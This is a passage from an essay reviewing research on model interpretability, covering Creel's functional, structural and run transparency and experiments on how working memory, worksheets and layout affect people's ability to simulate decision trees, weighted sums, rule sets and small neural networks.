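A defender of this view could reply that the code and the data together determine the model, so a person who understood both would in a sense understand everything. But the size limit then applies to the data. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text would take about 50 years to read around the clock at 250 words a minute, twice as long as working out one token by hand. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises the same difficulty for image classifiers by asking whether a description of vision must include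 an entire collection of training photographs.

Lillicrap and Kording accept this and doubt that anything better is available for complex tasks. Three rules are enough to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has written down a short set of rules for playing Go at the level of the best programs. People also know many unrelated facts about ordinary things such as balloons, and a system with similar knowledge has to store them. This makes a short description of the whole model unlikely, though a single decision may still have a short explanation.

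Training guarantees also don't show that the objective was the right one. The logistic regression for pneumonia could reach the best possible weights and still be dangerous, because low error on past patients was not what the hospital needed. If a doctor then changes the sign of the asthma weight by hand, the model becomes safer, but the proof no longer applies to its weights.

### Creel's three forms of transparency

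Creel's own classification allows for this objection because it applies to any program, including the one that training produces. **Functional transparency** means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. **Structural transparency** means knowing how the code carries it out. **Run transparency** means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. A person can have any one of these without the others.

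| Lipton's demand | Closest form in Creel | What Creel changes |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic transparency | Functional | Also covers the algorithm that the model has learned |
| Holding the model in mind | Functional | Asks for the general rules, with no need to grasp everything at once |
| Stepping through | Structural | One traced calculation is not enough |
| Decomposability | Structural | Also requires knowing how the parts interact |
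| None | Run | Adds the hardware and the data |

Creel points out that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the learning algorithm and the algorithm it produces. Lipton's algorithmic transparency covers only the learning algorithm. A deep network can therefore have a transparent learning algorithm and still be opaque as a classifier. This is true of GPT-2 small if knowing its training procedure counts as transparency.

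Functional transparency can also fail for reasons unrelated to model size. Climate models, for example, accumulate patches that programmers add to make the program work, without any theoretical reason. Training code with enough such patches would not meet Lipton's demand even if it produced a model with five weights.

Creel objects to stepping through a program as a test of transparency because some paths are much easier to trace than others. An input that immediately triggers an error message is easy to follow, but that doesn't make the program transparent. Tracing every path is impossible when there are infinitely many inputs, so a reader needs to know how the parts work together. This demand is stricter than Lipton's and harder to meet with a worksheet, because completing one calculation correctly would not satisfy it.

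Structural transparency also matters for training guarantees, because a proof about an algorithm does not cover mistakes in the code. When cosmologists implemented the same model with two standard software packages, they found coding errors their field had not noticed.

Run transparency is Creel's main addition. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the hardware of a telescope carried by a balloon and corrupt the data, and reading the code would not reveal it. For training, how much the run matters depends on the model. A record of the data and settings is enough to reproduce a logistic regression with a unique solution, but reproducing a network also takes a record of its random starting weights.

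Creel's other example is a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, partly from the number of earlier arrests. If police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crime, the score will reflect that bias. A reader could check the training proof, step through the score and read every weight without noticing the bias, because a positive weight on earlier arrests looks sensible. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew. A reader has to know how the police collected the arrest data to spot the bias in it.

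## What writing takes off working memory and what it leaves

Reading a curve, answering the questions in a tree and adding up a score all use some working memory, even with the model on the page. People who think a model must fit in the head would expect a printout to make little difference, while those who think time sets the limit would expect paper to hold almost everything a reader would otherwise have to remember. In some experiments on this dispute, researchers took a model away from people who had been reading it, and in others they gave people somewhere to write.

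### Trees and weights, in view and from memory

The most direct test comes from Bin Rawshan and colleagues, who recruited 340 people online. They trained a small neural network to sort wines by quality, or mushrooms by whether they were edible, from six measurements such as alcohol content or a mushroom's height. Participants saw only a simpler model that approximated the network. One group saw a decision tree of depth 2 or 3, another saw a weighted sum with three or six weights, and a third sometimes saw a tree and sometimes weights.

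Each participant did 40 trials of forward simulation. They saw the measurements for one wine or mushroom, chose which of two answers the network would give, and then learned its actual answer. In some trials the tree or the weights stayed on the screen, while in others participants had to remember them.

With the tree in view, people got 78.7% right on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine. From memory they got 63.9% on both (p < 0.001 for each difference), where guessing would give 50%. Without the tree, people lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

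Readers who could see the tree still did worse than they would have by following it exactly. The study used cases chosen so that the tree agreed with the network on 90% of them, so following it without error would have scored 90%. If errors were equally common on the other 10%, people gave the tree's answer about 86% of the time on mushrooms and 81% on wine, compared with 67% from memory. A path of two or three questions is a light load, so some participants may have ignored the tree because they had seen it fail.

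For people who saw weights, having them on the screen made no significant difference. This may be because weights are easy to memorise. On wine, people working from memory got 72.3% right with weights and 63.9% with a tree. But on mushrooms, even people with the weights in front of them got only 65.6% right, compared with 78.7% for people with a tree.

The researchers' earlier think-aloud interviews with 24 students suggest why. Some students multiplied measurements by their weights, but rounded heavily and skipped the inputs that seemed to matter least. Others did no arithmetic. They remembered only whether each weight was positive or negative, looked at whether the measurement was high or low, and formed an overall impression. One student, without the weights in view, recalled only that the first was minus 500.

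A reader who uses only the signs gains little from seeing the exact numbers. In the main experiment, the screen showed the measurements and the weights but not the products or the total, so readers had to do the arithmetic themselves. A worksheet or a calculator might have helped these readers much more than the display did, but the researchers tested neither.

The size of the simple model made no significant difference either. If working memory were strictly limited to four items, Cowan's estimate, performance should drop between three weights and six. There may have been no drop because people skipped the smaller inputs and so never tried to hold six. The range is also too narrow to show what happens with 20 or 40 weights.

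The study has weaknesses as a test of memory. Participants saw the network's answer after every trial, so they could have learned some patterns from examples alone, and no group went without an explanation. The 63.9% may therefore have depended little on remembering the tree. The researchers also excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results describe readers who already understood the format.

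### Why a tree is harder to remember

To explain these results, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a simulated reader. Its memory comes from ACT-R, a long-standing computer model of human thought. It stores each fact as a separate chunk, and each chunk has an activation

*A* = ln(Σ *t*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>−0.5</sup>) − *m* + ε

where *t*<sub>*j*</sub> is the time since the reader last used the fact for the *j*th time, *m* counts the ways in which the fact fails to match what the reader is looking for, and ε is random noise. The simulated reader recalls the chunk with the highest activation, provided that it is above a threshold.

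If someone read a weight once, 100 seconds ago, the sum is 0.1 and the activation is −2.3. If they also used it 25 and 4 seconds ago, the sum rises to 0.8 and the activation to −0.2. With a threshold of −1, the person would usually recall the weight in the second case but not in the first.

Each weight takes one chunk, so the larger weighted sum takes six. In a tree, each question takes four chunks, one for the input it tests, one for the threshold, and one for where each of the two answers leads. Each leaf takes one chunk. A full tree of depth 3, with seven questions and eight leaves, therefore takes 36.

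Following a three-question path through a decision tree from memory takes three recalls per question and one for the leaf, or ten in all. If each recall independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. A reader who forgets where a branch leads can't continue, while one who forgets one of six weights can still use the other five.

Someone recalling a tree from memory can also confuse two thresholds for the same input. One student described a wine tree that tested first whether alcohol was above 11 and later, on one branch, whether it was above 9.8. When the simulated reader tries to recall the later threshold, the earlier one also comes up, with a penalty of one point of activation because it matches the input but not the position in the tree. But everyone who uses the tree answers the first question, while only about a quarter reach any given question on the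 third level. Four times as much use adds about 1.4 points, which outweighs the penalty, so the simulated reader would tend to recall 11 instead of 9.8. A printed tree prevents this mistake because each threshold appears next to its question.

The simulation matched people's average scores across the 12 combinations of dataset, explanation and viewing condition, with a correlation of 0.91 and a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. But the researchers had tuned it to each participant's own answers, so the match shows that this account could be right but doesn't rule out others. In the simulation, rough multiplication got 48% right on wine, about the same as guessing, while the method based on overall impressions got 73%. On mushrooms, where the researchers thought the arithmetic was easier, multiplication got 63% and overall impressions got 53%.

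These chunks are in long-term memory, because participants had to remember the model from one trial to the next. The study therefore shows that people don't have to learn a tree if they have it on paper, but it gives less evidence about the working memory they need while they calculate.

### Changing the output

After forward simulation, the same participants did 40 what-if trials, in which they had to change one measurement by as little as possible to switch the network's answer. On wine, people who had learned the weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for people who had learned the tree (p < 0.001). On mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly.

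Students who can see the weights can run the calculation backwards. One student worked out that the total was 290 points above the switching point and that each unit of height added 90 points, so the mushroom had to be a little over three units shorter. With a tree, students changed a measurement enough to cross the threshold of the first or last question. Some repeated a change they had made before. In the simulation, this shortcut accounted for about 43% of the trials with trees and did worst of all the methods.

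The low scores probably reflect the simple models as much as the readers. A change that crosses a threshold in the tree may not be enough to change the network's answer, and in the simulation larger changes worked better. Bin Rawshan and colleagues noticed no effect of memory limits on these trials, but everyone had just finished 40 rounds of forward simulation and knew the material well. Asking people to change the output of the model they are reading would be a fairer test of reading on paper.

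### Holding intermediate results

Unlike a tree, which stays the same while someone uses it, a calculation keeps producing new numbers that later steps may need. Programmers have this problem when they trace a program, which means working out what it does with particular inputs without running it. In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) measured how many values people could keep track of. They recruited people online who knew Python and told them not to use pen and paper.

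In one experiment, 15 people saw ten variables, each paired with a digit, for two seconds apiece. When then given the variable names, they recalled about seven of the ten digits on average. This is higher than Cowan's estimate, probably because they had no other task in the meantime. Results varied widely, and five of the 15 averaged nine or more.

In the next experiment 14 people traced a program such as

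x = 3 + 4, t = x − 1, b = t + x

one line at a time. Each line disappeared once they had answered it. On average they made their first mistake at about line 8, which suggests that they could hold about six values while calculating. That was not significantly fewer than people held without the arithmetic, although different people took part in the two experiments.

The researchers sorted the 101 mistakes by type. In 53 of them, the wrong answer was what a person would get by mixing up two variables. With x = 7, t = 6 and b = 13, for example, someone who answers 1 for x − b has probably used t in place of b. The other 48 looked like arithmetic errors and tended to come earlier. This method probably overcounts mix-ups on later lines. Replacing one number in a sum gives at most four wrong answers when there are three earlier variables, but up to 12 when there are seven, so an arithmetic error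 is more likely to look like a mix-up.

Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested people on word lists of different lengths. Longer lists produced more errors, but people mostly gave another word from the same list and very rarely one that was not on it. Oberauer concluded that working memory capacity limits memory for which item goes where, while memory for the items themselves holds up. On paper, a value's position in a row or column shows where it belongs.

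The shape of a neural network therefore matters as well as its size. The example network with 110 weights has ten hidden units and one output, so a reader can calculate one unit, add its contribution to a running total and forget it. If the network had a second hidden layer of ten units, each of them would need all ten results from the first layer. The reader would have to remember ten values, and which unit each came from, until the second layer was finished, which is more than most people in these experiments could manage. Otherwise, the reader would have to recalculate the first layer for every unit in the second, so that part of the work would take ten times as long.

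In another experiment, Crichton and colleagues kept the whole program on the screen but blurred each line until the participant pointed at it, to record where people looked. In just under half of the trials, people worked from the top down, as a computer does. In the rest, they started at the last line and went back to find each value when they needed it, which meant remembering an unfinished calculation while doing another one inside it. People who worked backwards returned to each line 1.37 more times on average, and the researchers counted these returns as memory lapses.

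Some of those returns may have been deliberate, however, because glancing at a line again is a sensible way to use a display. When the researchers split the program into functions, which people opened one at a time, the two strategies led to about the same number of returns. For a printed network the top-down order is probably better, because the reader has already worked out everything a unit depends on before reaching it. But this works only if the reader has written down the earlier results.

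### Writing the values down

In *Using Tracing and Sketching to Solve Programming Problems*, Cunningham, Blanchard and colleagues studied the scratch paper of 135 students in an introductory programming course. One question started with *a* = 10 and *b* = 3 and repeated three steps for *i* = 1, 2 and 3: copy *a* into *t*, set *a* to *i* + *b*, and set *b* to *t* − *i*. Someone with a pencil can keep a record like this one.

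| Round | *t* | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| *i* = 1 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| *i* = 2 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| *i* = 3 | 11 | 5 | 8 |

Each step needs only one or two numbers from the written record, but without the record the reader would have to keep replacing old values with new ones in memory. Almost all the students wrote something down for this question. Of the 77 who wrote out the variables again in every round, 82% got the right answer, compared with 92% of the 26 who listed each variable's values in a row. Only three of the eight students who traced nothing were right, and one of the 11 who left their trace incomplete.

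These figures cannot show that writing caused the success, because the students who gave up halfway may already have been lost. Comparing results across questions is more informative, and it suggests that writing was associated with success mainly when the task was to step through a calculation. On the other questions that asked for a program's output, students who sketched did 15 to 25 percentage points better than those who did not. Sketching made almost no difference on a question that asked what a piece of code was for. On a task that required repairing faulty code, students who sketched scored lower (46% against 69%, p = 0.06).

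Xie, Nelson and Ko (2018), in *An Explicit Strategy to Scaffold Novice Program Tracing*, ran an experiment, which is better evidence about cause. They assigned 24 students in an introductory course either to learn a tracing method, which took five to ten minutes to teach, or to use their own methods. Students who learned the method went through the program line by line and kept a table of variable names and values, crossing out each old value when it changed.

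Both groups then predicted the output of six short programs. The students who had learned the method scored 30.0 out of 36 on average and the others 24.6, a gap of 15 percentage points (p = 0.049, one-tailed). The effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 0.72, so a random student from the first group would outscore a random student from the second about 70% of the time. The clearest gain was on a program with several variables and nested conditions, where 11 of the 13 students with the method got full marks. One student said he "didn't have to keep thinking about values because they were on paper".

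The experiment had 24 students and a p-value just below 0.05, so the true effect could be much smaller. Because of cancellations, the group given the method also had slightly more previous experience. The method told students to go line by line as well as to write, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The control group was also free to write, and its best students did, so the experiment compared keeping a systematic record with whatever students did unprompted. It probably underestimates the difference between having a workspace and having none.

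Even doing the whole calculation by machine doesn't make up for not knowing the rules of the language. In *On Students’ Ability to Resolve their own Tracing Errors through Code Execution*, Hassan and Zilles (2022) watched students trace programs in their heads and then check their answers with software. Five students could only run the program and see its output, and five could step through it line by line. The weakest students in both groups failed mostly because they did not know the language's rules.

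Many of the students believed that a function could return several answers, when it stops at the first. Students who saw only the output realised that their answer was wrong but blamed another part of the program. Some of those who stepped through the program saw the function stop and understood at once, while others saw the same thing and still came up with a wrong explanation. Students never corrected a misunderstanding that happened to leave their answer right. With only ten interviews, the study can't show how common any of this is, but it suggests that software that prints only the output helps a reader much less with a model than software that shows each step.

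### When looking takes longer than remembering

People don't always use an aid that would help them. Fu and Gray (2000) argue in *Memory versus Perceptual-Motor Tradeoffs in a Blocks World Task* that information on a page usually takes little effort to use, because storing it there takes the reader no effort and retrieving it often takes a single eye movement. As looking becomes slower, remembering can become the easier choice. They studied this by making information harder to reach in a task where people copy a pattern of coloured blocks.

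In *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, Gray, Sims and colleagues argued that people choose whatever mixture of looking and remembering takes the least time, and don't try to save their limited memory when that would take longer. Other experiments in this line of work found that people relied on memory when checking took only slightly more effort, even though they then made more mistakes.

A small difference in layout could undo much of the benefit of a printed model. If the weights of a linear model with 1,000 inputs are on one sheet and the patient's values are on another, someone working through it has to look back and forth 1,000 times. Reading three or four values at once and holding them in memory saves a second or two each time, but it brings back the risk of pairing a value with the wrong weight, the kind of swap that Crichton and colleagues recorded. Printing the two columns side by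 side removes the reason to memorize several values at once.

The students who thought aloud in the wine and mushroom study also sometimes relied on memory. One said that seeing the weights made no difference because he could "remember the whole thing". He may have been right about six weights, but others who relied on memory recalled the wrong threshold or forgot which input came next. So a test that only gives people access to a printed model may underestimate how well they could do if they looked at it every time.

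### Relating several quantities at once

A display or table can store quantities for a reader, but some questions require considering several of them together. The psychologist Graeme Halford measures such questions by how many things a person must relate in a single decision. Earlier researchers had counted stored items, but Halford (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, treats the number of things a person can relate at once as a limit on processing. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four.

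*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford et al., 2005) describes a test of the adult limit with 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading statistical graphs. Participants looked at bar charts of made-up data and completed sentences that described how the variables interacted. The charts stayed in view, so nobody had to remember the data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate fresh chocolate cake 8 and frozen chocolate cake 6, fresh carrot cake 9 and frozen carrot cake 4. The preference for fresh cake is 2 points for chocolate and 5 for carrot. It depends on the flavour, so this is an interaction between two variables. A third variable, such as icing, adds the question of whether this dependence differs between iced and plain cakes. Each further yes-or-no variable doubles the number of bars in a graph of the ratings, from 4 with two variables to 32 with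 five.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five variables people did no better than chance. To control for the amount of information on the page, the researchers compared one interaction between four variables with two separate interactions between three variables each, which took about the same number of bars and words. The difficulty must therefore have come mainly from how many variables people had to relate. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the study, reports that participants said things like "I kept losing information" after the harder problems.

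That remark leaves room for a workspace to help. Someone with a pencil could reduce the 32 bars to 16 differences, then to 8, and so on until one number remained. This takes 31 subtractions, or about two minutes at one second per reading and two per calculation. They would then know the size of the interaction and could perhaps check whether a given sentence described it correctly. They would still have to explain what the number meant. It is a difference between differences between differences, and writing down the steps does not make that idea easier to grasp. Halford and colleagues designed their problems to be hard to split up in this way, so the experiment doesn't show how much a worksheet would have helped.

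Newer work suggests people may miss relationships in far simpler charts. Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, showed people bar charts with four or six values for 15 seconds and asked them to look for interesting patterns. Each chart contained something improbable, such as a child who got shorter between the ages of 10 and 12. When the bars needed to notice it were apart, between 44% and 58% of people missed it. When they were side by side, between 0% and 32% did, depending on the chart.

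Four bars are within most estimates of working memory capacity, but they contain six pairs to compare, and six bars contain 15. Boger and Franconeri think people may be able to judge only one relationship at a time. Their participants weren't told what to look for, so the result is about noticing a pattern unprompted. They could presumably have compared any two bars if asked. A doctor reading a model for the first time is in a similar position, because nobody can say in advance which part will look wrong. Layout therefore influences which comparisons a reader makes, as well as saving time.

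Whether a model exceeds the limit on relating quantities depends on how its inputs interact, which can have little to do with its size. An additive model avoids most of the problem because a reader can take its curves one at a time. A full tree of depth 5 that splits on five different yes-or-no inputs has 32 leaves, the same as the number of bars in Halford's hardest problems. Following the tree to a leaf is quick, but explaining how the effect of one input, such as age, depends on the other four means relating all five. The academics in Halford's experiment could not do that even with the bars in front of them.

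A good name can reduce the number of things a reader has to relate. If three of the questions together show whether a patient is frail, a doctor can treat them as one variable and consider how frailty changes the effect of age. A printed page can include the name, but the name helps only readers who already know what frailty is or have time to learn it.

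## How performance changes with size when the model is in view

If working memory still limits a reader who can see the model, accuracy should hold up while the model is small and then drop once it has more than about four or seven parts. If time is the limit, a larger model should mainly take longer to use, and accuracy should fall only gradually as slips add up. To tell which limit applies, researchers have to keep the model on display and vary its size.

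### Filling in a worksheet

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked people to carry out a model's whole calculation and write down every intermediate result. The researchers had in mind someone like a defence attorney, who may want to check a client's risk score and argue about how a small change in the client's record would have altered it.

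The researchers recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Each person used a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The researchers had trained the models on made-up data with two, three or five inputs, and labelled the inputs with letters so that participants couldn't rely on knowledge of the subject.

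The tree was a flow chart. The worksheet for the logistic regression had a line for each input, with a blank for the value, the printed weight, and a blank for their product. It then had blanks for the sum of the products and for the total after adding a constant. Participants converted the total into a probability with a formula they could type into Google's search bar, and answered yes if the result was above 0.5. The network's worksheet repeated this layout for every unit, with one page per layer. The paper's text describes one hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet it prints has two such layers. With two inputs, the second layer raises the number of multiplications from nine to 18.

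Half of the correct answers were yes, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Right on the first calculation | Right on the what-if question | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 of 930 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

On the first calculation, people did better than chance with all three models, but their scores were low given that they had a worksheet and a calculator. If everyone who failed to work out an answer guessed, and half of the guesses were right, then about 54% of people worked out the tree's answer, 27% the logistic regression's and 20% the network's.

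Arithmetic slips can hardly explain this. The worksheet for the logistic regression took 8 to 14 steps, depending on the number of inputs. If slips were the only cause, people would have to make one at about one step in ten for only 27% to finish correctly. That is a hundred times the rate assumed earlier for a careful person. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants never understood what the worksheets for the logistic regression and the network asked them to do. The last line was probably the hardest because it involved a negative exponent. It was also unnecessary, since a total above zero always means yes.

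Participants took longer when a model required more operations, as Slack and colleagues had predicted. They counted three operations for each question in a tree and two at the end, so a path of five questions takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32. The networks took longer than the other models, and some runs lasted more than 30 minutes. At the speeds assumed earlier, the largest network, with 27 multiplications, should take about three minutes. Some of the slow participants may have taken a break, and typing numbers into a calculator takes longer than rough mental arithmetic. Still, if a reader did work at a tenth of the assumed speed, the largest network they could get through in ten minutes would have ten weights instead of 100.

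Slack and colleagues had planned to include models with ten inputs, but dropped them after seeing how long people took in the pilot studies. The experiment therefore stops at five inputs, too few for the logistic regression to test a cap near seven.

Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for the trees. A tree tests one input at a time, so it needs many tests to follow a slanted boundary in the data. Because the researchers also set no limit on depth, the trees probably covered a wide range of path lengths. The logistic regressions and the networks each covered a narrower range, and the two ranges did not overlap, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people did worse on networks because networks involve more operations or because of some other difference between the two kinds of model.

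Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. They add that no other kind of model in the study was that large. If the figure is right, this limit on steps is generous for most simple models. A tree would reach 100 operations on a path of about 33 questions, at three operations per question. A linear model would reach it with 25 inputs, counting two readings, a multiplication and an addition for each.

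### Changing one input without a blank worksheet

After each calculation, participants saw the same input with one value changed, for example from −85 to −89, and had to give the new answer. For the logistic regression and the network, the screen showed their earlier working but had no blanks for a new calculation. The researchers chose changes that left the answer the same half of the time, so repeating the first answer would score 50%.

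Accuracy hardly changed for the tree or the logistic regression, but for the network it fell from 60% to 54%. Slack and colleagues treat 54% as no better than chance. That conclusion depends on their correction for 28 statistical tests, which raised the p-value from about 0.03 to 0.78, but the gain over guessing is tiny even without the correction. People also spent much less time on the what-if questions than on the original calculations, so they can't have been redoing most of the arithmetic.

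When an input changes, the three models differ in how much the reader must recalculate. A reader of a tree has no calculations to update and follows the chart again. A reader of a logistic regression, or any other weighted sum, needs only one multiplication and one addition to update the sum. In the printed network, changing one of the two inputs alters three products in the first layer, potentially all nine in the second and all three at the end. The reader may therefore have to redo 15 of the 18 multiplications without being able to write down the results.

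A skilled reader can sometimes avoid this work. In the paper's printed example, the first layer produces 206.54, 16.42 and 0, all three units in the second layer produce 0, and the answer is no. Changing the input from −85 to −89 raises the first two numbers to 216.22 and 17.26 and leaves the third at 0. The second layer's weights on those two numbers are all negative or zero, and its units replace any negative total with 0, so all three still produce 0 and the answer is still no. The reader needs almost no arithmetic to see this but has to trace the effect of the change through two layers.

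The counts published by Slack and colleagues also allow a comparison they do not make. Among people who got the network's first answer right, 61% also got the what-if question right. Among those who got it wrong, only 43% did, which is worse than guessing. The figures are 72% and 46% for the logistic regression, and 83% and 59% for the tree. The network's overall score therefore combines people who could use their earlier working to some extent with people who probably started from a wrong total or misread the instructions the same way both times.

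These results suggest that displaying a finished calculation is a poor substitute for space to do a new one. But the experiment doesn't show that a second worksheet would have fixed the problem, because no group got one. Nobody worked from memory either, so the study doesn't directly measure how much the display helped. What-if questions always came straight after the first calculation, when people may have been tired or bored, especially after half an hour on a network. Easy arithmetic didn't guarantee right answers either. With the linear model, more than a quarter of the people who had just calculated the total correctly got the next answer wrong, although it took only one multiplication and one addition.

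### Longer lists of rules

Readers work through every part of a worksheet in order, but with a list of rules they have to find the ones that apply, so a longer list could be harder to use even if most of its rules turn out to be irrelevant. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* using decision sets, collections of independent if-then rules.

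Participants read rules about the preferences of imaginary aliens. A rule might be that an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is calm, and a list on the same screen showed which foods counted as dairy. In another version, the rules were for recommending drugs based on symptoms, with identical logic. The alien setting kept people from using what they knew about food or medicine. The rules stayed in view throughout, and the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed.

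The researchers varied three kinds of complexity, each in its own experiment:

- **Length.** The set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each outcome listed two or five items.
- **Intermediate concepts.** The set used one, three or five concepts built from the inputs. Some sets gave each concept a name on its own line and then referred to it by name, and others spelled it out wherever it was needed.
- **Repetition.** The relevant inputs appeared two to five times in the set.

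Lage and colleagues recruited 900 workers on Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 367, excluding most of the others because they failed practice questions. Participants had to predict the recommendation, check a suggested one, or say whether changing one input would affect whether a suggestion was right.

A year earlier, the same research group had run a similar study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). The group recruited 600 people and analysed data from 452, whose only task was to check suggested answers. Both studies fitted straight lines to the response times of people who answered correctly. The table multiplies the slopes of those lines by the range of sizes tested. Where it gives a range of results, they span the food and medical versions.

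| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 lines to 10 | 26 to 30 seconds longer | 8 to 9 seconds longer |
| From 2 items per outcome to 5 | 4 to 5 seconds longer | 5 to 7 seconds longer |
| From 1 intermediate concept to 5 | 18 to 34 seconds longer | about 24 seconds longer |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | 12 to 15 seconds shorter | 8 to 13 seconds shorter |

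Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts make a model harder for readers than added length does, and that repeating the inputs adds little difficulty. In the earlier study, new concepts also added difficulty, but extra lines added about as much over the range it tested. The later paper's evidence on length is somewhat inconsistent. The text reports a significant effect of length only in the food version, but the p-values are much smaller for the medical one.

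The design helps explain why concepts had such a large effect on performance. Lage and colleagues made every concept necessary for the answer, so readers had to work through all of them, but they could skip lines that did not apply. Extra concepts therefore added steps to each answer, while extra lines mostly increased the model's total size.

Researchers in both studies expected named concepts to save time, but readers took longer with them. A good name is supposed to let a reader treat several things as one chunk, but the names in these studies were new to the reader and often arbitrary. In one example, "windy" meant that the alien was checking the news or coughing. A reader who meets such a name has to find the definition on another line and remember what it said, which takes longer than reading the definition in place. Each named concept also adds a line. At the earlier study's rate per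 line, the added lines would account for most of the delay in that study, but in the later study they would account for less than half. A familiar name such as "frail" might have a different effect, and Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether familiarity, or using a concept more often, would change the result.

None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 experiments. In the medical version of the earlier study, however, accuracy fell as the rules got longer (p = 0.0001) and rose as they used more concepts (p = 0.0004). The paper reports a coefficient of −0.017 per line, but the size of the drop is unclear. If the coefficient is a change in log-odds, as the description of the method implies, accuracy falls by only one or two percentage points when the rules go from two lines to ten. If it is a change in probability, accuracy falls by about 14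 points.

Lage and colleagues think accuracy held steady because they had told people to prioritise it, so people took longer when the task was harder. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer report on the same experiments, describes pilot studies that give some support for this. When people had to answer quickly or within a time limit, they scored much lower because they preferred guessing to running out of time. Whether a larger model makes readers slower or less accurate may therefore depend mostly on how much time they have.

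The questions about a changed input were again the hardest. They took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than predicting the recommendation, and people got more of them wrong. Readers probably had to work out the original answer and then redo it with the change.

### Trees, tables and the length of the path

Format also affects how easily people can use the same information. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid, with binary trees, rules that tested one input at a time, and "oblique" rules that tested weighted combinations of inputs. Participants were asked to classify a case, check a statement against the model, and decide whether two models were equivalent. They answered more accurately, faster and with more confidence when using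 the tables, and they preferred the tables to the other formats.

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports that the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. A grid may be easier for newcomers because they only have to find the right cell.

Piltaver and colleagues varied the size of trees directly. They surveyed 69 computing researchers, staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia, 52 of whom finished the survey, about trees that sorted animals into groups such as birds and fish. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and stayed on the screen. People classified animals correctly 97.6% of the time and took 17.8 seconds on average. Four or five questions at four seconds each should take about that long, so the earlier estimates look reasonable for trees, though they are too optimistic for networks.

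The time readers took depended mainly on how far down the tree they had to go. In the classification task, they took significantly longer when the leaf was deeper in 13 of 18 comparisons, but depth had no effect on accuracy. The total number of leaves mattered less, and only for nontrivial questions. The number of leaves mattered more when people had to search the tree for an unusual property, such as being a bird that can't fly. They got only 73% of those questions right, and data-mining experts did far better than students (89% against 64%).

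However, people judged how easy the trees were to understand almost entirely by total size. The average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves and at only 0.57 with depth, and more than 90% of people found a tree with four leaves easier than one with ten. Lipton distinguished the size of a model from the computation needed for one prediction. People's ratings follow the size, while the time they need to classify a case follows the computation. A size limit based on these ratings would therefore exclude larger trees that people can still use correctly.

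Accuracy also differed widely between the two tree experiments. People classified animals almost perfectly but got only 77% right on the trees of Slack and colleagues. The animal trees were small, had meaningful names, and were used mostly by people with training in computing. The other trees compared letters with numerical thresholds, could be many levels deeper, and were used by paid members of the public. Piltaver and colleagues also found that meaningful names mattered to readers, based on stated preferences rather than performance.

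*Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares a small tree with larger displays that give identical answers. People learned to classify vehicles approaching a military checkpoint as hostile or not, based on three facts: whether the vehicle had several occupants, whether it was slowing down or stopping, and whether there was any other sign of a threat. One group learned a tree with three questions and four exits, which could reach a decision after any question. Another learned a complete tree that always used all three facts, with seven question nodes and eight leaves. The last group learned a table that listed all eight cases with their risks.

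People learned the small tree faster, applied it more accurately under time pressure, and recalled it better in a surprise test later. All of these differences were large. The small tree has seven items (three questions and four exits), and the complete tree has 15. These results don't establish a cap near seven, because the experiment had only these two sizes of tree and performance could have declined steadily between them. Learning speed and recall also measure memory, and nobody disputes that people can memorise only a limited amount. The demands on memory probably also explain why the table did poorly here after doing best in 2011, since a table is good for looking up a case but eight separate cases are a lot to learn.

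### Looking for a drop near seven

None of the experiments that kept the model on display found a sudden loss of accuracy near seven parts. People using ten lines of rules were about as accurate as people using two, apart from the uncertain decline in the 2018 medical version. Accuracy in classifying animals stayed the same as paths grew longer, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between three weights and six. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment on housing prices in which people simulated longer models less accurately, but it compared only two sizes, which is too few to show where a cap lies.

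The worksheet experiment gives another reason to doubt that a capacity of seven explains people's errors. Its logistic regressions had at most five inputs, so they were well within Miller's limit and mostly within Cowan's. People also wrote down every product, yet only 64% got the answer right. The most likely causes of the errors are the instructions and the arithmetic.

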